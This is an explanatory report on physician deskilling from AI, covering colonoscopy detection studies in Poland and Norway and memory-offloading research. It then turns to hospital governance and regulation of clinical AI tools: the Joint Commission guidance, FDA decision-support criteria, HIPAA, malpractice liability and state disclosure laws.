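The American Medical Association's (AMA) 2026 survey produced two figures for the share of physicians concerned about skill loss, 88% and 28%, which seem to contradict each other. The AMA asked physicians how concerned they were that AI tools "will lead to loss of skills" in three groups of people. The 1,163 respondents rated their concern for each group from 1 (not at all concerned) to 5 (very concerned).

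| Loss of skills in | 1 or 2 | 3 | 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current medical students and residents | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Colleagues | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| Yourself | 49% | 23% | 28% |

The 28% is the share of physicians who chose 4 or 5 for themselves. The 88% also includes those who chose 3, which the AMA calls "mildly" concerned. But it can't be the share concerned about their own skills, because only 51% chose 3 or more for themselves, and even for trainees the share is only 85%. The AMA doesn't explain its calculation, but most likely 88% of physicians chose 3 or more for at least one of the three groups.

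Physicians worried more about their colleagues losing skills than about losing their own. Both levels of concern can't be accurate on average, because every respondent is also a colleague of other physicians. Physicians with less than ten years in practice were more likely to worry about their own skills (35%) than those with more than 30 years (21%).

In a different US survey, published in June 2026, a much higher share of physicians, 77%, worried about losing their skills by relying too much on AI (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). If that survey counted mild worry, the AMA's comparable figure would be 51%, and different wording could explain some of the remaining gap.

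### Four endoscopy centers in Poland

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician passes a camera through the large bowel. The physician looks for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The usual measure of how well physicians do this is the adenoma detection rate (ADR):

$$\text{ADR}=\frac{\text{colonoscopies in which the physician finds an adenoma or cancer}}{\text{all colonoscopies}}$$

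Physicians with a higher adenoma detection rate (ADR) prevent more cancers. In randomized trials, software that marks growths on the screen raised the ADR by about 8 percentage points on average.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021. The centers were in a trial where the date of the examination determined whether the software was on, so the same physicians worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations without AI from the three months before the software arrived with those without AI from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each center after the change, to give everyone time to get used to the software.

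The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years of experience. They found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards on days without AI. That is a fall of 6.0 percentage points, or 21% in relative terms. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall, but the true fall could be small.

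The result surprised the researchers, who told The Hospitalist that they had expected experienced clinicians to be less affected. If the patients were alike in both periods, physicians in the winter missed an adenoma in about one in five of the patients in whom they would have found one in the autumn.

The endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per colonoscopy after the change as before (0.063 and 0.062). The fall in detection seems to have been mostly in ordinary adenomas, though there were too few advanced ones to rule out a substantial fall in those too.

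### What else changed that winter

In a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changes at the same time can look like an effect of AI. The biggest change at the Polish centers was in workload. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software arrived to 1,382 afterwards, even excluding the first 100 at each center. Hurried endoscopists spend less time looking and find less, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the increase in workload, rather than AI, could explain the result.

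Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, so the centers could take more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were rushing.

The mix of patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower the detection rate, because endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and only 15% of younger ones. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should raise the rate. Adjusting for both barely changed the result. But the researchers didn't know why 37% of patients were examined, so they couldn't fully check whether people from the waiting lists were less likely to have adenomas.

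The fall was also very uneven. The rates after the change in this table follow from each center's published totals.

| Center | Before AI | After AI, on days without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 21% | −8 |
| 2 | 22% | 21% | −1 |
| 3 | 40% | 28% | −12 |
| 4 | 23% | 19% | −4 |

The centers that started with the highest rates fell most. This is typical of regression to the mean, because an unusually good three months is partly luck and the next three are usually closer to average. Without Center 3, the rate falls from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The endoscopists show the same pattern. The five women went from 37.5% to 22.4% and the 14 men from 25.2% to 22.4%, so the women account for more than 60% of the total fall. There is no obvious reason why AI would harm women's skills more, but they started with the higher rate. Budzyń and colleagues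 mention regression to the mean as a possibility, along with the idea that good endoscopists have more skill to lose.

The examinations with AI are the best reason to doubt that skill loss is the whole explanation. An earlier trial had found that this software raised detection by a relative 20% or so. If only the endoscopists' unaided skill had suffered, their detection rate with AI should have been around 34%, which is 1.2 times their 28.4% rate before they had AI. It was 25.3%, lower than that earlier rate. Something seems to have reduced detection that winter both with and without the software. A heavier workload or different patients would have that effect.

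But a bad habit could also explain the result. The software can mark only what the camera shows, and an endoscopist who relies on it may examine the folds of the bowel less thoroughly even when it is on. The study can't separate these explanations.

Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from the same numbers that if working with AI makes physicians worse without it, randomized trials that alternate days with and without AI will overstate its benefit. That winter, the detection rate with AI was 3 percentage points higher than without it, but 3 points lower than in the autumn before AI was introduced.

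### A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss

The next large test came from Norway in June 2026. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to identify the type of growth. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

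| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced group while they had it. After its removal, neither group was clearly better or worse than at the start. (The less experienced group's 36.3% looks like an improvement, but their patients in the last phase were older, and the difference disappears after adjustment.)

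Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. A drop in performance could therefore be real but temporary. For the experienced Norwegians, the odds of finding a polyp after they stopped using AI were 0.93 times the odds before they started, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure of 0.69 falls below that interval, so a lasting loss that large is unlikely, though a smaller one is possible.

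The Norwegian trial offers only limited reassurance. AI didn't improve the experienced endoscopists' results while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skills. The trial also didn't count polyps under 5 mm. If the Polish endoscopists mainly missed small polyps, as their steady detection rate for advanced adenomas suggests, the Norwegian trial could have missed the same problem.

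Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced. But endoscopists may have improved for other reasons over those three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

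### Forgetting, or paying less attention

Someone who has done colonoscopies for 28 years is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. If AI did cause the Polish fall, a change in attention is a better explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that clinicians used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when detection software was on, and another in which physicians reading mammograms found less when they expected computer support. If so, the Polish physicians had picked up a bad habit but kept their skill, which would also fit the Norwegian result.

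Experiments on memory show how such a habit can form. In *Let it Go*, 320 students had to remember to do something later, with reminders that were always, sometimes or never reliable. When the reminders unexpectedly disappeared, students whose reminders had always been reliable did worse than those whose reminders had never been reliable. Answers to questions during the wait showed that the students with reliable reminders had stopped keeping the task in mind.

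A brain-scan study from University College London examined what happens to information in the brain when people rely on a reminder. Scarampi, Sachdeva and colleagues published it in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, and Nonalgorithmic describes it. The researchers showed 36 young adults sets of pictures, then told them to remember the pictures for a test, forget them, or rely on a reminder that would come with the test. They trained a computer model to tell from the scans whether a person was trying to remember or forget. When they applied it to the people relying on a reminder, it classified 76% of those moments as forgetting. The trace of the pictures in the brain also faded until the researchers could no longer detect it.

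The model could output only "remembering" or "forgetting", so the 76% means that relying on a reminder looked much more like forgetting than like remembering, not that people forgot 76% of the pictures. Scarampi and colleagues consider this sensible, because memory is limited and there is little point in storing what a reliable reminder already holds. They don't know the long-term effect. The experiment tested whether people kept a few pictures in mind for a short time, so it provides little evidence about whether a cardiologist still knows how to treat atrial fibrillation after a year of using OpenEvidence.

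A little brain activity remained in people relying on a reminder, and the researchers suggest that these people may have kept some trace of the pictures in memory to check whether the reminder was right. A physician likewise needs some knowledge of their own to check an AI answer.

### From finding growths to asking questions

The colonoscopy results apply only loosely to language models. Detection software runs automatically during every examination, but the endoscopist still has to steer the camera and look at the screen, and so keeps practicing most of the skill. A physician decides when to consult a language model, and one who asks for a treatment plan before thinking about the case may skip the reasoning entirely. By this argument, language models pose a greater risk of losing skills.

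On the other hand, many questions to OpenEvidence are about facts such as doses, which physicians looked up in books long before AI without anyone calling it skill loss. The colonoscopy studies don't show which of these effects is larger, and a loss of reasoning skill would be harder to notice. Clinics can calculate an endoscopist's detection rate every month, but few physicians have a comparable record of how often they reach the right diagnosis unaided.

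People can lose office skills by relying on software. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. That system wasn't AI, and the accountants had used it for much longer than most physicians have had a language model.

### Learning with AI from the start

The survey respondents worry most about people who haven't acquired the skill yet. Early-career physicians are also the heaviest users of OpenEvidence, so if AI hinders learning, it will affect them most.

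There is some evidence that AI does not harm beginners in endoscopy. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later, independent work of six endoscopists who had trained with or without AI. Those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures, but with only six people, one talented trainee could produce that result.

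The results for the seven less experienced endoscopists in Norway are harder to interpret. Over an average of 17 months between their first phase and their last, they did hundreds of colonoscopies without becoming measurably better at unaided detection. AI may have kept them from learning, or they may have had little left to learn, since Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after the first 300 colonoscopies. Telling these explanations apart would have required a comparison group that practiced for the same 17 months without AI.

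An experiment in software engineering tested learning with a language model more directly. Researchers at Anthropic gave 52 engineers a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others 67%, Lenharo reports. The group with the assistant did particularly badly on questions that asked them to find errors in code. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so the result went against its commercial interest.

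The weakness at finding errors is the most worrying part for medicine, because hospitals rely on physicians to catch AI's mistakes. A resident who copies a good plan from AI may treat today's patient well and still be unable to spot a bad plan next year. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Lenharo that such people are "borrowing skills from the AI". But the engineers did one short task and took the quiz straight afterwards. Residents see similar cases repeatedly over several years, and supervisors question them, so they have many more chances to learn what they skipped the first time.

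The assistant may have left doctors with less practice. *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills* (Setionago, 2026) describes experiments suggesting that reminders improve performance but give people less opportunity to learn to remember unaided. If the same applies to diagnosis, a tool could give excellent answers and still make its user a worse diagnostician.

### Which skills are worth keeping

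Some physicians think the fear is exaggerated. At a conference covered in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, compared AI with keyhole surgery. He used to worry that young surgeons who trained on keyhole and robotic operations wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, "they don't need to open the belly", because surgeons can now deal with many complications without open surgery.

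This is a good argument about skills that a new technology replaces. If detection software eventually finds every adenoma and is always available, the unaided detection rate will matter about as much as a surgeon's skill with an obsolete instrument. The argument is weaker for diagnosis and treatment. Surgeons can tell whether a keyhole camera is working without knowing open surgery, but as long as physicians are the safeguard against AI's errors, they need to know medicine to tell whether an AI answer is wrong.

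Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told the same conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". He sees part of his job as working out which skills clinicians need to retain. That decision has to come first, because clinicians who practiced every skill without AI would get little benefit from it.

### Practice without AI, and answering first

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. Banner Health, a large US health system, scrutinizes every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). But Mori told Lenharo in June that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

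Regular practice without AI may not be enough to preserve physicians' skills, judging by an accidental test in the Polish study. After the software arrived, endoscopists performed 47% of the colonoscopies in the study without it, far more unaided practice than any hospital is likely to schedule. If AI caused the fall in detection, this practice did not prevent it. An endoscopist who treats a day without AI as an inconvenience may not learn much from it, and planned practice with feedback on what the physician missed might work better.

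Physicians could also commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Psychologists call methods like this cognitive forcing, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying them. Some tools already work in this order, including AI Consult in Nairobi and the one in the Nigerian study. The studies of both tools measured the care that patients received with AI, so we can't tell from them whether clinicians kept or improved their own skills.

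Answering first should help trainees learn, because they have to do the reasoning and then find out whether it was right. But it takes longer, and a resident with a full list of patients can easily type a careless guess to get to the AI's answer.

To test it, a residency program could randomly assign some residents to answer before consulting AI and let the others consult it whenever they like. Both groups would work through the same cases without AI at the start and end of the year. Nonalgorithmic proposes the same kind of measurement, and also proposes counting how often clinicians check an answer against its source and tracking whether they keep checking as their trust in the tool grows. Adding a group with no AI at all would make the comparison more informative, but a program might struggle to keep residents off AI for a year because most young physicians already use it.

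## The rules hospitals and regulators apply

A residency program needs a policy if it wants trainees to give their own answers before they consult AI, but only 28% of physicians in Doximity's November survey reported clear policies at work. Other rules and guidance still apply. A major accrediting body has issued voluntary guidance for hospitals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software, and federal privacy law limits where patient data can go. State law governs malpractice and, in some states, what physicians must tell patients about AI.

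### What the Joint Commission asks of hospitals

The Joint Commission is a nonprofit that evaluates more than 23,000 US healthcare organizations and programs. In September 2025 it published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose nearly 3,000 members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies, according to CHAI (2025). Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* covers clinical tools as well as software for notes, scheduling and billing. It has seven elements:

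1. Set policies on AI, put someone with technical expertise in charge, and keep the hospital's board informed.
2. Protect patients' privacy, and notify them "when appropriate" that AI directly affects their care.
3. Encrypt patient data, restrict access to it, and limit by contract what vendors may do with it.
4. Ask vendors how they tested a tool, then keep checking it after installation, most often if it informs clinical decisions.
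5. Report AI-related harm and near misses confidentially to an independent organization.
6. Look for risks and biases, such as a tool developed on young, healthy patients that works less well for older ones.
7. Train staff on each tool and its limits, and make sure they know where to find the hospital's policies.

The seventh element is the most relevant to Doximity's finding, because a hospital whose physicians don't know its AI policy has fallen short on training, even if the policy is excellent.

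Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that none of this is binding except where it restates existing law. Because the second element includes the words "when appropriate", one hospital could notify patients about every use of AI and another about almost none, and both could claim to follow the guidance. The Joint Commission could apply pressure, because many hospitals use its accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments, but so far it has chosen a separate, voluntary certification instead.

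The guidance mostly assumes that the hospital has bought or built the tool and can therefore question the vendor and write audit rights into a contract. It fits less well when physicians sign up for a tool without the hospital, as many at Mount Sinai did with OpenEvidence, because the hospital then has no contract with the vendor.

### Certification and error reports in 2026

In May 2026, CHAI published "playbooks" for putting the guidance into practice. More than 150 people from over 100 healthcare organizations helped write them, HIT Consultant reports. The Joint Commission launched its certification a week later, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Hospitals can apply even if the Joint Commission doesn't accredit them (MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*).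 Hackensack Meridian Health was the first health system to earn the certification, Hughes (2026) reported in August in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*.

The certification covers how a hospital manages AI. It doesn't evaluate individual products or decide which uses are appropriate, the law firm Hooper Lundy notes. A certified hospital could manage AI well and still use a mediocre answer tool, so a physician there would have to look elsewhere to find out how often the tool is wrong.

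Error reports could eventually help with that. In August, ECRI, a nonprofit that works on patient safety, opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Pooled reports can show that a tool has given the same wrong dose in five hospitals, a pattern no single hospital would notice. But the network will receive few reports of errors that physicians miss, such as omissions.

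### When software counts as a medical device

Whether a regulator checks the tool itself depends on whether it is legally a medical device. Device makers have to meet federal safety requirements, and they need FDA's permission to sell riskier products. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes clinical decision support from the definition of a device if it meets all four criteria below. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria, but its interpretation is not binding. The table's verdicts on the two kinds of product are based on that interpretation, and FDA has not endorsed them.

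| To escape device rules, software must | Clinical answer tool | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Not analyze medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and monitors | Meets it for typed questions | Meets it for typed questions, but many chatbots also accept images |
| 2. Work with medical information about a patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines | Probably meets it | Doubtful |
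| 3. Support or give recommendations to a health professional | Usually meets it | Fails it when the advice is for patients |
| 4. Let the professional review the basis of a recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software | Uncertain | Probably fails it |

The first criterion depends on the kind of data the software analyzes. The 76-year-old man's creatinine result is medical information, and so is a cardiologist's written report on his electrocardiogram (ECG), the recording of his heart's electrical activity. The ECG tracing itself is a pattern, and repeated measurements can be one too. For example, FDA considers software that analyzes just five consecutive intervals between heartbeats to look for an irregular rhythm to be a device. The detection software in the colonoscopy studies also fails this criterion because it analyzes images.

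For the second criterion, FDA expects the literature behind a recommendation to be reliable, complete in what matters and backed by evidence. A curated library of journals and guidelines fits that description, but a chatbot fits it less well because it may take its answer from a personal blog. Even a clinical answer tool can fall short, because it can add claims that none of its sources contain.

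Software that takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from a report and gives the physician a prioritized list of treatments meets FDA's third criterion, but software that gives a directive doesn't. Until 2026, a tool that offered only one option was at risk of failing the criterion. FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It made the change on 6 January without asking for public comment, according to the National Law Review.

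The change is sensible in one respect, because the old approach gave companies a reason to pad a correct answer with worse alternatives. The man needs warfarin because of his mechanical valve, and a list with apixaban in second place would be worse than warfarin alone. But if nobody has entered the valve into the tool, it may recommend apixaban alone. FDA doesn't explain who decides that only one option is appropriate, and the software can't detect what the physician left out.

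The fourth criterion is the hardest for a language model to meet. FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software, and that the output point out missing information. UpToDate Expert AI moves toward this by displaying its assumptions. Linked references also help, but they may not be enough, judging by one of FDA's examples, a program that ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. FDA considers it a device because the physician can't open the full study reports and because the program doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient. By that standard, it's doubtful that an answer would meet the criterion if it recommended apixaban for a man with failing kidneys and linked to the abstract of ARISTOTLE, a trial that excluded patients like him.

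Urgency also affects whether software counts as a device. FDA doesn't accept that a physician can review the basis of a recommendation during a critical, time-sensitive decision, and it cites automation bias as a reason. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. An emergency physician can ask the same answer tool about a stroke in progress and then about a rash, but whether the tool is a device depends on the use its maker intends. Terms of use that rule out emergencies may help the company more than they change what emergency physicians do.

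### How a general chatbot can avoid the rules

A chatbot that fails one of the four criteria is not automatically a device. The criteria exempt software that would otherwise be a device, and software is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. FDA infers that intention largely from what the maker claims. A company that sells a model for any use, and warns users not to treat its answers as medical advice, can argue that its product has no medical purpose.

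Rather perversely, a company that builds a tool for physicians, with a curated library and linked sources, has to satisfy the four criteria, while a company that offers physicians less support for its answers may avoid them by promising less. In practice, FDA has not scrutinized either kind of company much. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

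FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the January revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington considers it less radical than he suggested, because it keeps many existing policies (Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026)).

In August, FDA addressed language models more directly in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. It proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A tool that summarizes a guideline would rank low on independence, and one that orders the drug itself would rank high. But the paper leaves open which generative AI functions are devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion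 Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For answer tools and chatbots, that is the most important question. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away. FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

### A patient's details in an unapproved chatbot

Suppose a hospital physician is about to see the man with atrial fibrillation. The note from his last visit, drafted by an AI scribe, leaves out his mechanical heart valve. The physician pastes the whole note into a general-purpose chatbot, using a personal account, and asks which anticoagulant to prescribe. The hospital hasn't approved the chatbot and has no agreement with its maker.

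The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal law on medical privacy, applies as soon as the physician submits the note. It allows hospitals to share a patient's information for treatment, but a company that handles the information on the hospital's behalf must first sign a business associate agreement, a contract that commits it to protecting the data. Without one, the physician has disclosed the man's information unlawfully, even if the answer is correct and the company never trains a model on the note. AI companies sign these agreements for some products they sell to organizations, but a personal account doesn't normally come with one.

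Even with an agreement, sharing the whole note wouldn't have been acceptable. HIPAA generally limits such disclosures to the minimum necessary, and choosing an anticoagulant didn't require the man's name or record number.

The physician could have avoided the problem by removing everything that identifies the patient. HIPAA offers two ways to do this. An expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small, or the physician can delete 18 types of identifier, which is called the "safe harbor" method. These include names, record numbers, telephone numbers and all dates more specific than a year, such as the date of the visit. Ages up to 89 are allowed. "A 76-year-old man with atrial fibrillation, 85 kg, creatinine 3.0" would normally pass, unless the physician knows that somebody could still identify the patient from it.

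The hospital must treat the disclosure as a breach unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. If it can't, it must notify the man within 60 days of finding out about the disclosure and report the breach to the federal government. HIPAA doesn't let him sue, though some state laws may. The government can fine the hospital, which must also have penalties for staff who break its privacy rules.

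### Who is liable if the advice is wrong

The chatbot recommends apixaban, the physician prescribes it, and a clot forms on the man's valve and causes a stroke. His malpractice claim would depend mainly on state law. He would have to show that the physician owed him proper care, provided worse care than a reasonably competent physician would have, and harmed him as a result. A competent physician would have looked for a mechanical valve, which his older records mention, before choosing the drug, and the chatbot's recommendation is no defense for failing to do so.

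If the physician is an employee, the hospital will usually be liable too, because employers are responsible for their employees' negligence at work. The man's lawyers could add that the hospital was itself negligent in giving its staff no rules on AI. The chatbot's maker would be harder to sue successfully. Its terms of use probably warn against relying on it for medical decisions, and apixaban was a reasonable answer to the question the physician asked. The case against the company would be stronger if the note had mentioned the valve and the chatbot had recommended apixaban anyway, but the physician would still have prescribed a drug that is wrong for this patient. Courts have little experience with harm from language models' medical advice, so nobody can be sure how they would divide the blame.

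FDA's fourth criterion makes it harder for physicians to shift blame to the company that makes the software. Decision support is exempt from the device rules on the assumption that the physician reviews the basis of each recommendation and makes the decision. A company that relies on this exemption can cite the same assumption when something goes wrong. The physician remains responsible, although physicians in trials have often failed to catch errors in AI advice.

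In October 2026, provider groups asked FDA to change this by making technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices based on generative AI, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The argument is sound for testing, since no physician can run 10,000 test questions before using a tool. But the groups also have an interest in moving costs to someone else. FDA can make companies test their devices, but it doesn't decide who pays damages after a stroke. And if the chatbot in this case isn't a device, a new rule for devices wouldn't cover it.

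### What a clear policy would have said

A workable hospital policy could consist of six instructions:

1. Use only the approved tool for questions that include patient details. Deleting the name does not make it safe to use another one.
2. You may use other tools for general questions, such as how kidney disease affects the choice of anticoagulant.
3. Before you prescribe on AI's advice, check the drug and dose against the current US label and the patient's full record.
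4. Tell patients about AI where state law requires it, in the words the hospital provides.
5. Report wrong answers and accidental disclosures to the patient safety office on the same day.
6. If you need a tool that isn't on the list, ask the AI committee, which will reply within two weeks.

The first instruction would have prevented the privacy breach, and the third might have prevented the stroke. The last is easy to overlook. Physicians use unapproved tools because they find them useful, and if a hospital bans these tools without offering a good alternative, physicians will probably just use them on their personal phones.

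### Telling patients

Whether this physician has to tell the man about the chatbot depends on the state. Since January 2025, California has required messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information to include a disclaimer saying so and explain how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are exempt. The law also doesn't cover a physician who consults AI and then talks to the patient, so in California this physician wouldn't have to tell the man.

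Since September 2025, Texas practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes have had to tell their patients. The law counts treatment recommendations based on a patient's medical record as a diagnostic purpose. A second Texas law, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires disclosure of AI use in health care services and treatment, with extra time in emergencies. Illinois has a narrower rule for psychotherapy, under which therapists need a patient's written consent before they use AI, including an AI scribe, to record or transcribe a session.

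*Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports on a nationally weighted survey in which only about one in four US adults were comfortable with healthcare providers using AI. Nearly a third were neutral, which leaves somewhat more than 40% who were not comfortable. When asked whether a provider or a chatbot would better help them understand their care plan, 88.4% chose a provider.

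Among people who had used AI for their own healthcare, 36.6% had at least a lot of trust in it to interpret lab or imaging results, compared with 10.4% of those who hadn't. Among college graduates, 46.3% favored physicians using AI for second opinions, compared with 14.6% of people without a high school diploma. Attitudes didn't clearly differ by political affiliation. Handler and colleagues caution that a single survey can't show whether using AI makes people trust it or people who already trust it are more likely to use it.

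A patient might welcome a scribe that lets the doctor look up from the keyboard but object to a chatbot that picks the drug, and a question about "using AI" doesn't distinguish between the two. General notices don't either. Patients learn very little from a sentence about AI in the registration forms. If the doctor says "I looked this up with an AI tool and checked it against your records," they can ask what the tool recommended. The man with the valve might even have replied that his surgeon had told him he could only take warfarin.

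### What physicians want, and what stricter rules would cost

Physicians want more safeguards. When the American Medical Association asked them in its 2026 survey what would help them adopt AI, 88% said validation of safety and efficacy was important, and 86% said the same of assurances about data privacy. Their top priorities for regulation were clear liability for errors and monitoring of tools after they reach the market. Of those surveyed, 85% wanted to be consulted on, or responsible for, adopting AI in their practice, and 92% wanted more training.

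Current rules meet some of these wishes much better than others. HIPAA already protects privacy, at least for tools the hospital has a contract for. The Joint Commission's guidance suggests including clinicians in AI governance but doesn't require it. Validation has the most support but the weakest legal backing, because the maker of an answer tool that isn't a medical device doesn't have to prove to the FDA that its answers are right.

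The best argument for stricter rules is that hundreds of thousands of clinicians were already using OpenEvidence when the first of the summer's large comparisons with general-purpose models came out. No drug company could reach that many patients before outsiders had examined its evidence. In an August press release, the AMA called for FDA oversight of generative AI in proportion to risk (AMA).

Business groups worry about delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too lax could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, who would bear the cost of such rules, but its concern is reasonable. FDA aims to decide on the most common type of device application within 90 days, not counting the time companies take to answer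 its questions, and AI companies may replace a model several times a year. Delay can also harm patients, because a physician who can't use an answer tool may rely on memory instead. Textbooks, another source of answers, don't need FDA approval.

The speed of change is a good reason not to require a full review of every new version. FDA already has a partial solution for devices, which lets a maker agree on a plan for future changes and then make them without a new application. Rapid change does not justify skipping tests, though, since Feng and colleagues finished their comparison in under two weeks. A company could pay for an independent test of that size with every major update, preferably one that counts errors, and publish the results even if they are unfavorable.

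Testing after release will matter even more if FDA relaxes its requirements before release. In its discussion paper, FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty at the start in exchange for strong monitoring later, Covington reports. That would be reasonable only if monitoring involves more than waiting for complaints. Physicians would have to check a random sample of real answers against patients' full records, because someone would report the man's apixaban case to ECRI only if they connected his stroke with a question his physician typed weeks earlier.
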